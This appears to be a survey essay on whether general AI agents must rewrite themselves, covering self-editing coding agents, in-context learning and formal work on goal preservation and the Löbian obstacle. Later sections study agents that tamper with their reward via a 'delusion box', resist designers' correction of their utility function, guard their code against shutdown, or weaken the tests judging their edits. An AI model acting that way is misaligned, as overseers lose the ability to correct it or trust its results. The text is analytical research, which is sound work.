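Younger and Redd (2010), in *Computing by Means of Physics-Based Optical Neural Networks*, tested small networks that learn with fixed weights on hardware that multiplied using light. One network had to work out the weight of a single connection from examples of its inputs and outputs. It took about 13 steps, comparable to ordinary training, but needed 29 neurons and 100 connections to replace that one adjustable weight. They accepted the extra size because changing weights in optical hardware took milliseconds, while the light signals could change in nanoseconds. Keeping the weights fixed can therefore make learning faster on some machines.

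People had to design those learning methods and build them into the weights by hand. *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent* (Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell, 2001) instead used ordinary training to find a learning method. In related work, training produced a recurrent network that could learn any of a set of two-variable quadratic functions from 30 examples.

Frozen language models are similar in that ordinary training sets their weights, and they then learn from their context. Van Duijn and colleagues note that this kind of learning, at the time of use, now has a growing role. Dherin and colleagues also give a formula for the small change of weights that would have the same effect as a context. For a simplified block, it is

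ΔW = W[A(C, x) − A(x)] · A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

Here A(x) is the output of the block's attention layer when the block receives only the input x, and A(C, x) is the output when it also receives the context C. The attention layer combines information from different parts of the text. W is the weight matrix that comes next, ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and ‖A(x)‖ is the length of A(x).

Suppose W = (1, 3), A(x) = (1, 0) and A(C, x) = (1, 1). With the context, the block computes 1×1 + 3×1 = 4. Without it, the result is 1. The formula gives ΔW = (3, 0), so the new weights are (4, 3). With these weights, the block computes 4×1 + 3×0 = 4 without any context.

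The correction generally changes with the question x, even when the context C stays the same, so no single change of weights can exactly replace the context. The model also never computes the correction. The equation holds even for a network with random weights, which has learned nothing useful, so it can't by itself show that a model learns from its context.

The evidence for useful learning comes from experiments in which Dherin and colleagues gave transformers examples of a linear function. The implied weight changes reduced the error much as actual training on those examples did, and pointed in similar directions. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the mathematics but leaves the analysis of models trained on language to later work.

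Researchers also disagree about whether language models learn anything new from their context or only retrieve abilities they already had. A frozen model that could only retrieve would be a poor example of a fixed program that learns. Dherin and colleagues cite one experiment in which giving the examples random labels did little harm to performance, which suggests retrieval, and another in which larger models did start to learn from switched labels.

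### Memory in place of self-modification

Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, apply the interpreter argument to networks. They compare networks that can change all their own weights with networks that have fixed weights and a memory. A large enough fixed-weight network can keep the self-modifying network's weights in its memory, calculate how that network would change them, and store the result. It will then give the same outputs as the self-modifying network for any sequence of inputs. A self-modifying network can also imitate one with a memory, by leaving some of its weights unchanged.

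A fixed network can imitate one that rewrites its own weights only if it is large enough to store the changing weights. A layer that connects 1,000 units to 1,000 others has a million weights but only 1,000 output activations. If the other network rewrites all those weights, the fixed network needs somewhere to keep a million changing numbers.

Kirsch and Schmidhuber also found a reason to prefer self-modification. A network has to get its starting weights from somewhere, usually from a training method that people designed. If the aim is to do without such a method, any weights that the network cannot change will never get useful values. Kirsch and Schmidhuber concede in a footnote that random values might be enough.

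In one set of experiments, networks started with random weights and modified themselves, and the versions that performed better got more running time. On an easy choice between two options, this worked no better than making random changes and keeping the best. On the harder task of balancing a pole on a cart, the self-modifying networks improved faster. These were small tests, but they suggest that self-modification may help find a good learner, even though a fixed network could imitate that learner once it existed.

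### Whether an agent keeps learning

Whether a fixed program can keep learning indefinitely, as one might require of a general agent, depends on what counts as a single behaviour. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) show this in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*. They define an agent as any function that takes a history of actions and observations and gives probabilities for the next action. They then choose a set of basic behaviours, called a basis, and describe learning as switching among them. An agent stops learning if it eventually follows one basic behaviour forever; otherwise it is a continual learner.

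They prove that any agent fits this description for infinitely many bases that do not include the agent itself. Whether an agent counts as a continual learner can therefore depend on the basis. Suppose the basis for the tank program is all programs with a constant threshold. The tank program behaves like "always 5" and then like "always 7", so it stops learning after one false alarm. If the safe level kept shifting and a similar program kept adjusting t, that program would be a continual learner. But if the basis also included "adjust t after each error", that program would be following one basic behaviour from the start, so it would no longer count as one.

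Abel and colleagues consider the objection that this makes their definition empty. They reply that any definition of learning probably needs some arbitrary reference point, and that practical limits usually suggest a sensible one. For a neural network, the natural basis is the set of all possible settings of its weights. That is a good reply for an engineer building a particular network, but it doesn't settle this dispute, because the two sides more or less start from different bases.

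Their experiment also shows that an agent can keep learning without new code. They used Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate of how good each action is and adjusts it after each result. The agent had to find rewards in a small grid world that had a 1 in 1,000 chance at each step of switching between ten versions. They compared two agents, each with a fixed learning rule. The agent that always made adjustments of the same relative size collected more reward than the one whose adjustments shrank to nothing.

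### Speed, memory and data

Whether a general agent's program "must change" is therefore mostly a question of description. The interpreter argument refutes the claim that some behaviour is impossible for every fixed program. Nearly everyone accepts the weaker claim that something controlling the agent's behaviour must change, and whether we call that thing a program makes no difference to what the agent can do.

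The disagreement about computation is more substantial. An agent that keeps its lessons in its context has to process them again for each new job, unless it stores some of the intermediate results. Training on them once takes more work at the start but can save time later. To save computation, Dherin and colleagues tried a version of this, combining many of their temporary corrections into one lasting change to the weights. In a one-layer network, this change had nearly the same effect as the full context, even on new inputs.

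Memory is another limit, because a fixed program can imitate a learner only if it has room for everything that learner changes, and a language model's context has a maximum length. The amount of data matters too, since one method may need thirty examples to learn a task and another thirty thousand. An agent using the slower method would gain from replacing it, unless its fixed program could already learn a better one, as Hochreiter and colleagues' networks did. How often real agents reach these limits, and whether rewriting themselves then helps, depend on the systems people can build.

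## What systems that modify themselves have achieved

Since 2025, researchers have built several agents that rewrite part of their own software and keep the changes. Most are coding agents, because an agent that can repair other people's programs can also edit the one it runs on. These agents show how much an agent can gain from rewriting itself, and how much its designers still kept fixed. None is a general agent, so they can't show whether a general agent must rewrite itself.

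### Editing the code around a frozen model

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires proof that a change to itself will help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, used tests instead because they considered such proof impossible in practice for AI systems. For example, a testing tool built for one setup may confuse the agent in another.

The system starts with one simple coding agent, made up of a frozen language model and some Python code for running commands and editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. That agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The copy then takes a coding test, and joins the archive if it can still edit code. Low scorers can also be picked, so a change that lowers the score at first can still lead to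 a better agent. This happened twice in the ancestry of the best agent.

The agents could change their tools, prompts and ways of working. They could not change the model's weights, the archive, the rule for picking parents or the tests that judged them. The tests were samples from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems in open-source Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed:

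| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any edits | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system, after 80 rounds | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent writes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| System always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, so system always edits the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the first agent wrote every edit, the agents could still get better at coding, but the editor stayed the same. That version made more than half of the full system's progress, gaining 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot. The rest is probably not chance, since three runs of the full system on Polyglot had a standard deviation of only 2.3 points. The archive, which people wrote, mattered even more than the editor's ability to improve.

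The best agent's new features included replacing chosen lines instead of whole files, and making several attempts at a task before a model picked the best one. Some of the improvements also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the code the system developed on SWE-bench scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the original code. But the code from the Polyglot run added only about one point when Zhang and colleagues switched models.

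### Editing the editor

The Darwin Gödel Machine has a hand-written step that turns test results into an instruction about what to improve, and its agents cannot edit that step. The system also relies on self-editing being a coding task, since an agent that became better at writing poetry would not become better at editing its own code.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combined the code that performs tasks and the code that makes edits into one program in *Hyperagents*, and let the editing code rewrite the whole program, including itself. The model, the tests and the rule for choosing which earlier versions to modify stayed fixed. The score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, roughly the same gain as the Darwin Gödel Machine's.

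They also tried tasks other than coding. In one, the agent predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and its median accuracy over five runs rose from 0 to 71%. The first agent scored 0 only because it gave its answers in the wrong format, and tossing a coin would have scored about 50%. A hand-built reviewer scored 63%. The Darwin Gödel Machine scored 59% after people adapted its instructions to the task, and the difference between that and 71% might be chance. The system had therefore developed an editing procedure about as good as one that people wrote for the task.

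A transfer experiment gives clearer evidence that better editing code helps. Zhang and colleagues froze editing code that had developed on paper review and robot training, then gave it 50 rounds to produce an agent that grades solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Its graders had a median accuracy of 62%, while graders produced by the original editing code scored 0. Transferring only the code that performed the earlier tasks raised the score to 10%.

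Transferred code seems to help mainly with speed. When the editing code could keep changing for 200 rounds, systems that started from scratch reached 61% and those with transferred code reached 64%, a difference that was not statistically significant. This fits the argument that a better method saves time, but it doesn't show that the original method could never have reached the same level.

Much of what the editing code had added to itself was for keeping records of scores across rounds and of which changes had worked. According to one entry, an earlier change had "over-corrected", leaving an agent that accepted 94% of papers. Designers could have built this record-keeping into a fixed program from the start, but here the system added it without anyone telling it to. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not yet establish improvement that speeds itself up.

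### Choosing which edits to keep

An agent usually edits itself after looking at one failed task, which may give it little evidence about the cause. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets agents compare failures on two tasks, or compare their own attempt at a task with one by an agent from another branch of the archive.

Suppose one failed task uses parts 1 to 4 of an agent's code and another uses parts 3 to 6. If a single fault caused both failures, it must be in part 3 or 4. A random guess between those two parts is right half the time, compared with a quarter of the time when guessing from either task alone.

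The system edits only the scaffold, and tests on coding tasks guide the search. With a frozen Qwen model, it raised the score on 60 Polyglot tasks from 50.8% to 93.2%, and on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks from 68.3% to 78.3%. With the same number of tests, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, an earlier system that favours agents whose descendants do well, reached 77.9% on Polyglot and 73.3% on SWE-bench. The SWE-bench gap is only three tasks, so the Polyglot gap is more convincing. Removing either kind of comparison lowered the Polyglot score by at least 13 points.

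*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, 2026) describes ELITE, a system in which a coding agent improves itself without using coding tests. The agent proposes seven improvements and builds each in a separate copy of itself. Its frozen model then reads the seven programs, judges which edits are worth keeping, and writes a new version that combines the changes that work well together. Automatic checks confirm that this version runs, but no agent attempts a benchmark task until the process is over.

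The table shows average results from three runs with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The two older systems guided their search with tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified.

| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Test attempts during the search | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – | – |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 810 | 43 |
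| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 800 | 16 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 0 | 5 |

The older systems gained more than 26 points on the tasks used to guide them and almost nothing on the other two benchmarks. A system can therefore make a large gain on one benchmark mostly by adapting to that benchmark. But the code that the original Darwin Gödel Machine developed on SWE-bench also doubled its score on Polyglot.

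Without its simple checks, ELITE's average score across the three benchmarks fell to 52.0%, below the starting agent's 62.7%. Self-editing also helped a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5. Starting from a different scaffold, ELITE raised the model's SWE-bench Pro score from 71.7% to 83.3%.

But the choice of model can matter more than the edits. With the weaker Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE raised the SWE-bench Pro score from 33.3% to 45.6%, still below the 60.0% that DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored with the same starting scaffold and no self-editing.

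### Changing the weights

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a language model writes its own training data, called self-edits, and then trains on them. The model receives a reward when a self-edit improves its performance, so it learns to write more useful ones. Computing the reward for one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds because the system trains and tests a model each time. The model's weights change, but the designers chose the training procedure and the reward.

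As SEAL's self-edits accumulated, its performance on earlier tasks gradually declined, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. This happens because the same weights support many abilities, so training on something new can disturb what the model already knew, whereas adding a note to a file leaves the old notes unchanged. SEAL did not train its model to retain earlier lessons, so later methods may forget less. *STABLE* (2025) adds a gate that checks each self-edit for forgetting and can block the edit or reduce its size.

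Products seem to rely mostly on shallower changes. Zhou and colleagues' survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (August 2026) found that practical systems tend to use saved resources and scaffolds that people can inspect and edit. Wilf-Townsend remarked in 2025 that no general-purpose model yet learned through everyday use, but a leading company may have released one since.

Some people think that frozen models lack something essential. Notes can carry facts and rules from one job to the next, but some skills, like riding a bicycle, are hard to put into words. If a general agent has to acquire such skills as it works, notes may not be enough.

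The coding systems give this argument some support. Zhang and colleagues say that the underlying model limits the Darwin Gödel Machine, and Liu and colleagues say that better evidence helps only if the model can work out why an agent failed. Still, frozen models improved a great deal with new scaffolds, and they can learn from examples in their context. The argument also doesn't show that an agent must change its own weights, since a company could retrain it every month on records of its work. And an agent that did train itself while in use could run the same training code throughout, so people who think a fixed program is enough could count it as an example.

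### When a higher score makes later learning worse

An edit can raise an agent's score but leave it worse at learning. Suppose an agent must label numbers between −1 and 1, and the correct rule is plus for positive numbers and minus for negative ones. Its eight examples are −0.8, −0.6, −0.4, −0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, but someone has mislabelled 0.4 as a minus.

The agent's current method can draw one boundary. It puts the boundary at 0 and gets seven of the eight examples right. The agent then edits itself so that it can draw three boundaries, and puts them at 0, 0.3 and 0.5. It now gets all eight right, but it will mislabel every new number between 0.3 and 0.5, a tenth of the whole range, whereas the old rule would have labeled every new number correctly.

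More examples would correct this if the agent stopped at three boundaries. But if it adds boundaries whenever it finds an error, it can keep adjusting its rule to fit each one. With seven boundaries, it could fit any labels for its eight examples, even random ones, so a perfect score would not show that it had learned anything.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, use a similar example and prove a general result. They measure a set of rules by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the set can label in every possible way. For rules with up to d boundaries, this is d + 1. Let G be the set of all the rules that an agent could ever reach by editing itself. The agent has a guarantee of learning if and only if, for some finite number K,

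VC(G) ≤ K.

Given the bound K, some number of examples is enough to get within any chosen error ε of the best rule in G, with any chosen probability 1 − δ, whatever the examples are about. That number grows roughly as (K + log(1/δ))/ε². Without the bound, no number is enough for every case. A separate limit for each version of the agent isn't sufficient, because an agent that can always add another boundary has no limit overall.

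Wang and colleagues propose accepting an edit only if it reduces the error on separate examples by a set margin and keeps the new version within a family of rules whose capacity the designers have capped in advance. Every accepted edit then very probably reduces the true error by at least some amount τ. If the error starts at 30%, the lowest possible error is 10% and τ is 2 percentage points, the agent can make at most ten such edits.

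An agent that could edit these tests might have reason to weaken them, since weaker tests would let through more edits that raise its score. Wang and colleagues therefore say that the tests must stay fixed or change only in ways that preserve the cap. This is a good argument for keeping some part of a self-modifying system fixed.

The theorem is a limited objection to self-modification, because it concerns a worst-case guarantee and assumes that examples come independently from an unchanging source. An agent that loses the guarantee may still learn, since large neural networks often learn well where such guarantees are very weak. The limit also depends only on which rules an agent can reach, so a fixed program that can reach the same rules by changing its memory faces it too.

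A more immediate danger is that an edit fixes some failures but breaks things that used to work. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, give a condition for adopting a change to a scaffold:

change in overall success ≥ L − (1 − Z)δ

Z is the share of tasks the agent currently fails, and L is the gain on those tasks, measured as a share of all tasks. δ is the largest average change, up or down, that the edit may cause on the tasks the agent currently solves. If the right-hand side is above zero, the edit improves performance overall.

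For example, if an agent fails 20% of its tasks and an edit raises its success on those by 30 percentage points, L is 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 points. If success on the other 80% changes by an average of 5 points, the worst possible loss is 4 points, so overall success rises by at least 2. If it changes by an average of 10 points, the loss could be 8 points, which would outweigh the gain.

Nobody knows these quantities exactly, so Cai and colleagues estimate them from a sample of tasks and subtract an allowance for error. This creates a ceiling on the success rate at which the rule can approve edits. If the rule permits an average change of 5 points on tasks the agent already succeeds on, and the allowance for error is 2 points, the rule can't approve any edit once the agent's success rate is above about 93%, even if better versions exist. Measuring each edit's actual losses can raise the ceiling,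 but requires more testing.

Reliable steps may also lead to a dead end. Cai and colleagues construct a case in which a helpful first edit leaves an agent unable to produce another acceptable one. ELITE does not require reliable steps. In one run, its score rose from 60.0% to 86.7%, although two of the five accepted edits lowered it.

### Editing itself or building a successor

A model that helps engineers write the training code for the next model has not modified itself. Its own weights and scaffold stay the same, and people decide what to do with its work. Zhou and colleagues make a similar distinction. They count a change as self-evolution only if it alters the agent's own reusable parts, so they exclude AlphaEvolve's search for better algorithms, which improves the programs it is working on. AI could therefore greatly speed up AI development without any system rewriting itself, much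 as Good's ultraintelligent machine could build a better machine instead of modifying itself.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a less clear case of self-modification than its name suggests, because each agent edits a copy and the original stays in the archive unchanged. It still seems fair to call the whole system self-modifying, since it adopts the copies automatically and lets them write later edits. Its agents might one day rewrite the scripts that train their own model, but Zhang and colleagues left that for future work because training is expensive.

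These experiments support the claim that agents can benefit from editing themselves and from improving how they do it. They give much less support to the claim that a general agent must do so. A fixed editor produced much of the progress in the Darwin Gödel Machine, and every system depended on parts that its agents could not change.

The improvements also kept working after the editing stopped. Liu and colleagues froze the scaffold that their system had developed on SWE-bench with a Qwen model, then combined it with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It scored 75%, compared with 45% for the original scaffold. Tests on 60 coding tasks can't show whether a frozen scaffold would be enough over years of unfamiliar work.

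## Whether an agent can justify changing itself

Today's self-editing agents follow rules that people wrote, keeping a change if it raises a test score or if a model rates the new code above the old. An agent that decided for itself whether to accept a change would have to reason about the agent it would become. That agent might pursue a different goal, or pursue the same goal but reason badly. Researchers have studied both dangers using mathematical models far simpler than any real system.

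### Keeping the same goal

Omohundro argued that an agent will usually keep its goal, because a new goal would look like a mistake when judged by the current one. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) modeled this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent.

At each step, an agent in the model chooses an ordinary action, such as a chess move. It can also choose the utility function that it will use from the next step on. A utility function u gives every history of events h a score between 0 and 1, and the agent tries to maximise the expected total

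E[u(h₁) + γu(h₂) + γ²u(h₃) + …]

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later scores count for less.

Once the agent can change itself, this formula is ambiguous in two ways. The u could be the agent's present utility function or the one it will have at the future moment being judged. The expectation could assume that the agent will keep acting as it does now, or that it will act as the changed version would. A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. Ignorant and realistic agents both use their present utility function, but an ignorant agent predicts that it will keep acting as it does now even if it changes itself, while a realistic agent predicts how the changed version would act.

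In the paper's example, a chess program discovers a bug that lets it type a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. Suppose that a win scores 1, anything else scores 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Winning every game from the next one on would be worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The program currently wins 80% of its games. With the new utility function, it would have no reason to prefer good moves and would win perhaps 10%.

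| Agent | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of changing it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 | Changes it |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | Either |
| Realistic | 8 | 1 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic agent gives itself a perfect score and then plays terribly. The ignorant agent is indifferent to changing itself, so it may wreck itself by accident. Only the realistic agent refuses to change its utility function, as Omohundro predicted. It refuses because it foresees how it would play afterwards and judges the result by its current utility function. Without that foresight it would be indifferent, and if it judged the result by the new utility function, it would approve the change.

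Everitt and colleagues proved that this holds generally. If a realistic agent starts with the best possible policy (its rule for choosing actions), every version it turns itself into will also act optimally by the original utility function, at least in situations that arise. The designers therefore don't have to penalise self-modification, which is useful because a blanket penalty would also discourage harmless edits, such as one that makes the code faster.

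The result is limited, though, because it assumes that the agent starts with the best policy. Such an agent cannot gain by changing its policy, whereas most reasons for self-modification apply to agents that are slow or mediocre. The theorem also implies that the agent will keep its original goal even when that goal is a mistake. A realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct its utility function. If it is supposed to learn its goal gradually from people, it may prefer to stop learning and keep the goal it has. It may also remove a built-in habit of trying new things, since exploring usually gives worse results in the short run.

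Ordinary learning, such as Q-learning, doesn't count as a change of policy in this model, because the agent still follows the same rule for turning its history into actions.

### Tampering with the evidence, and staying alive

An agent that would never change its utility function might still tamper with the information the function receives. For example, a chess program could keep its goal but alter the board so that it always appeared to have won. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) models this with a "delusion box", which lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them.

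An agent that receives rewards as part of its observations can use the box to set every reward to the maximum of 1. Let P be the agent's probability that its world contains such a box, and r the average reward it expects if there is a box but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P per step, and not using it is worth at most 1 − P(1 − r). The agent will therefore use the box once

P > 1/(2 − r).

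If the agent earns an average reward of 0.5 without the box, it will switch to the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. Ring and Orseau note that the Gödel machine's design would not prevent this. Agents that seek a fixed goal or correct predictions would use the box too. The exception is an agent that seeks knowledge, because it could learn nothing about the outside world from observations it had made up.

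Orseau and Ring had shown in a companion paper that an agent able to edit its own code is in a sense mortal, since it can turn itself into something that no longer pursues its utility. In the later paper they also let the environment overwrite the code. They considered a simple case in which the only alternative program repeated the same action forever and earned nothing. A reward-seeking agent with a delusion box then had the same best strategy as an agent that cared only about preserving its code, because its reward was guaranteed as long as its code survived.

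Such an agent would guard its program closely and do nothing its designers wanted. The argument assumes idealised agents with unlimited computing power, so it is not a forecast about real ones. But it does show that an agent can preserve its utility function without doing the job that function was meant to describe.

### Trusting a successor's reasoning

Even if the goal is safe, the agent still has to decide whether the new version will reason well. It usually can't do this by predicting what the new version will do, because an agent that could predict every decision of a smarter successor would already be as smart. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. MIRI's *New report* (2015) concludes that a self-improving agent must reason about its successors in abstract terms.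 In the same way, a beginner can be confident that a chess champion will win without being able to predict the champion's moves.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, studied an agent that trusts only proofs. It has a safe default action, such as doing nothing, and an inventive component that suggests alternatives. It takes a suggested action a only if the suggestion comes with a valid proof, in some formal system T, that

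expected utility of a ≥ expected utility of the default.

Suppose the agent is considering replacing itself with a successor of the same design. The successor will either take its default action or do something that T proves is at least as good. Whatever T proves is true, so the successor will do at least as well as its default. But the agent has to make this argument inside T, where it cannot justify the claim that whatever T proves is true.

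The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write Prov(X) for the statement that T proves X. For any T strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, as *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) puts it in symbols,

if T proves (Prov(X) → X), then T proves X.

In other words, T can prove "if I prove X, then X is true" only when it can prove X anyway.

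Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves Prov(X) → X, and add to T the assumption that X is false. The enlarged system can prove that T does not prove X. But T fails to prove X exactly when adding "X is false" causes no contradiction, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's result, it must be inconsistent. Adding "X is false" to T therefore causes a contradiction, so T proves X.

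For the agent, X is "this action is at least as good as the default". The agent doesn't know which actions its successor will choose, so it needs T to prove Prov(X) → X for every possible action. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove X for every action, including the disastrous ones, which would make T worthless as a guide. With a sensible T, the agent cannot approve its successor, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle. The agent could check any single proof its successor showed it, but it can't vouch in advance for proofs it hasn't seen.

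An agent that never changes its program faces the same problem if it reasons about its own future in this way, because this model treats doing nothing as choosing an identical successor. Fallenstein and Soares argue that the problem affects the Gödel machine because the machine cannot rule out that its own axioms are inconsistent. If they were, the unchanged machine might accept a proof of anything, and might by luck take the best possible action. The machine therefore can't prove that any change is strictly better than staying as it is.

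The difficulty also arises outside mathematical proof. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie many models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy, become inconsistent when agents can form statements that refer to themselves. It offers two replacement logics that avoid the inconsistency.

### Why the agent can't just trust itself

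One way round the obstacle, which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff discussed in 2013, is for each successor to use a weaker system. Let T₀ be the standard axioms of set theory. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can then approve a successor that uses T₆, because T₇ includes the assumption that whatever T₆ proves is true. After seven such rewrites the agent reaches T₀ and can justify no more. An agent that starts at T₁₀₀₀ can justify a thousand rewrites, but it would use them up quickly if it treated each moment of staying the same as a rewrite.

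Giving the agent an extra axiom stating that its own system is reliable does not work, because Gödel's result makes any such system inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the practical problem with an agent that wants someone to press a button and does not care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice a moment later. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or find a good argument that the button will still get pressed. Because it trusts its later self's reasoning, it concludes that the button will get pressed either way, and it waits. The later self reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

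They call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses ordinary set theory can't trust its later self in this way, so it presses the button immediately. The obstacle therefore prevents endless delay, and a good remedy has to let the agent trust its successors more, but not so much that it keeps leaving the button for them to press.

### Partial remedies

Fallenstein found an endless sequence of systems in which each one justifies trust in the next, so an agent can rewrite itself any number of times. But the trust covers only claims that would fail by some definite time if they were false. This includes "The AI never destroys the world", which would fail on a particular day if it were false, but not "Someone will eventually press the button", which no amount of waiting would refute. To use the sequence, designers have to state the agent's goal in the permitted form, for example as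 a total in which later rewards count for less.

Another approach restricts what the agent may change. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting a successor think but not act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean putting some of its code off limits. A reader commenting on *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* proposes that the agent prove only that its successor acts on proofs in T and builds only successors that follow the same rule. The agent would not try to prove that those actions are good. The reader admits that such agents could never improve their basic logic.

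Another approach uses probability instead of proof. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a system can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities without contradiction, provided that it never knows them exactly. If it gives a statement a probability between a and b, it is certain that this probability lies between a and b. For example, if the probability is 0.7, the system can be certain that it lies between 0.69 and 0.71, but need not be certain that it is exactly 0.7. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls this a "loophole" in the logician Alfred Tarski's theorem that such a system cannot define truth for its own statements.

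The result has serious limits. It shows that suitable probabilities exist but, as *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* acknowledges, gives no way to compute them. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that the system can't give any positive probability to the claim that it is coherent and obeys an internal version of its own rule. And according to Fallenstein and Soares, the procrastination paradox affects the system almost the same way it affects the agents that use proofs.

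*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it thinks for longer. Suppose it hasn't yet calculated the millionth digit of pi and gives a 10% chance that the digit is 7. It expects that the calculation will make it certain that the digit is 7 (a 10% chance) or certain that it isn't (a 90% chance). The average of those future beliefs is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0, or 10%, the same as its present estimate. In general, its present estimates come to match what it expects to estimate later, so it doesn't expect its later self to be wrong in any particular direction.

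This is a weaker kind of trust than the proof-based agent needed. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that the reasoner can access its future beliefs only with limited precision. Its early beliefs can also be almost anything, and trusting its later beliefs differs from trusting its later actions.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) deal with actions. They credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, and they look for agents that would see no reason to change how they decide. Many agents would see a reason. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $10, and on tails it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, committing to pay has an expected value of $45 (half of $100 minus half of $10). After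 heads, paying only loses the agent $10. An agent that considers only its present situation would refuse, so before the toss it has a reason to rewrite itself into an agent that pays.

Demski and colleagues use "updateless" agents, which always take the action they would have wanted to commit to in advance. Such an agent pays without rewriting itself. They prove that it never strictly prefers to modify itself, assuming that each modification can change its response to only one situation and cannot lead to further modifications. The proof also assumes that the agent estimates the value of its own future choice as accurately as if it already knew the best option. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. Research notes titled *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* find that an error in this estimate carries over to the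 conclusion, so the error must shrink to zero as the agent learns.

This theorem, like the one about realistic agents, describes an agent with nothing to gain from changing itself. Neither theorem shows how an agent with poor methods could safely approve better ones, which is the case that matters most to people who think a general agent must rewrite itself.

### Tests instead of proofs

One objection is that nobody builds agents that justify their changes by proof. Coding agents such as the Darwin Gödel Machine accept edits to their own code based on test results, so Löb's theorem has not been an obstacle for them. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that AI began to succeed when researchers moved from logic to statistical learning. It adds that a proof about the outside world depends on assumed probabilities, so such a proof is no more reliable than a statistical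 estimate.

MIRI conceded that real agents are unlikely to rely entirely on proofs. Fallenstein and Soares reply that logic is a natural tool for reasoning about source code, even though it is a poor one for reasoning about the physical world, and that an agent would probably use it when it needed to be very sure of a property of its next version. They also expect similar problems in systems that don't use proofs, as happened with the probabilistic system.

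Tests can also miss flaws, and the risk accumulates when an agent changes itself many times. A version that fails 5% of the time will still pass 60 independent tests in a row about once in twenty tries. If each edit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of damaging the agent's goal undetected, the chance that the goal survives 1,000 edits is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. That may be tolerable for a coding assistant whose owners can restore an earlier version, but not for an agent that nobody can correct. The objection therefore seems right that agents can modify themselves, but it gives much weaker support for the claim that they can do so with high confidence.

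Proofs may also be more practical if they only have to establish a limited property. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a system that can rewrite the interpreter it runs on, but only if each change comes with such a proof. A language model can write both the change and the proof, and a small trusted program checks them. In one example, changes may add new abilities but must not alter the results of existing programs. The system accepts a change that lets a number act as an instruction to multiply, because existing programs such as (+ 1 2) still give the same result. After that change, (2 3 4) gives 24. The system rejects a change that would double every numerical result.

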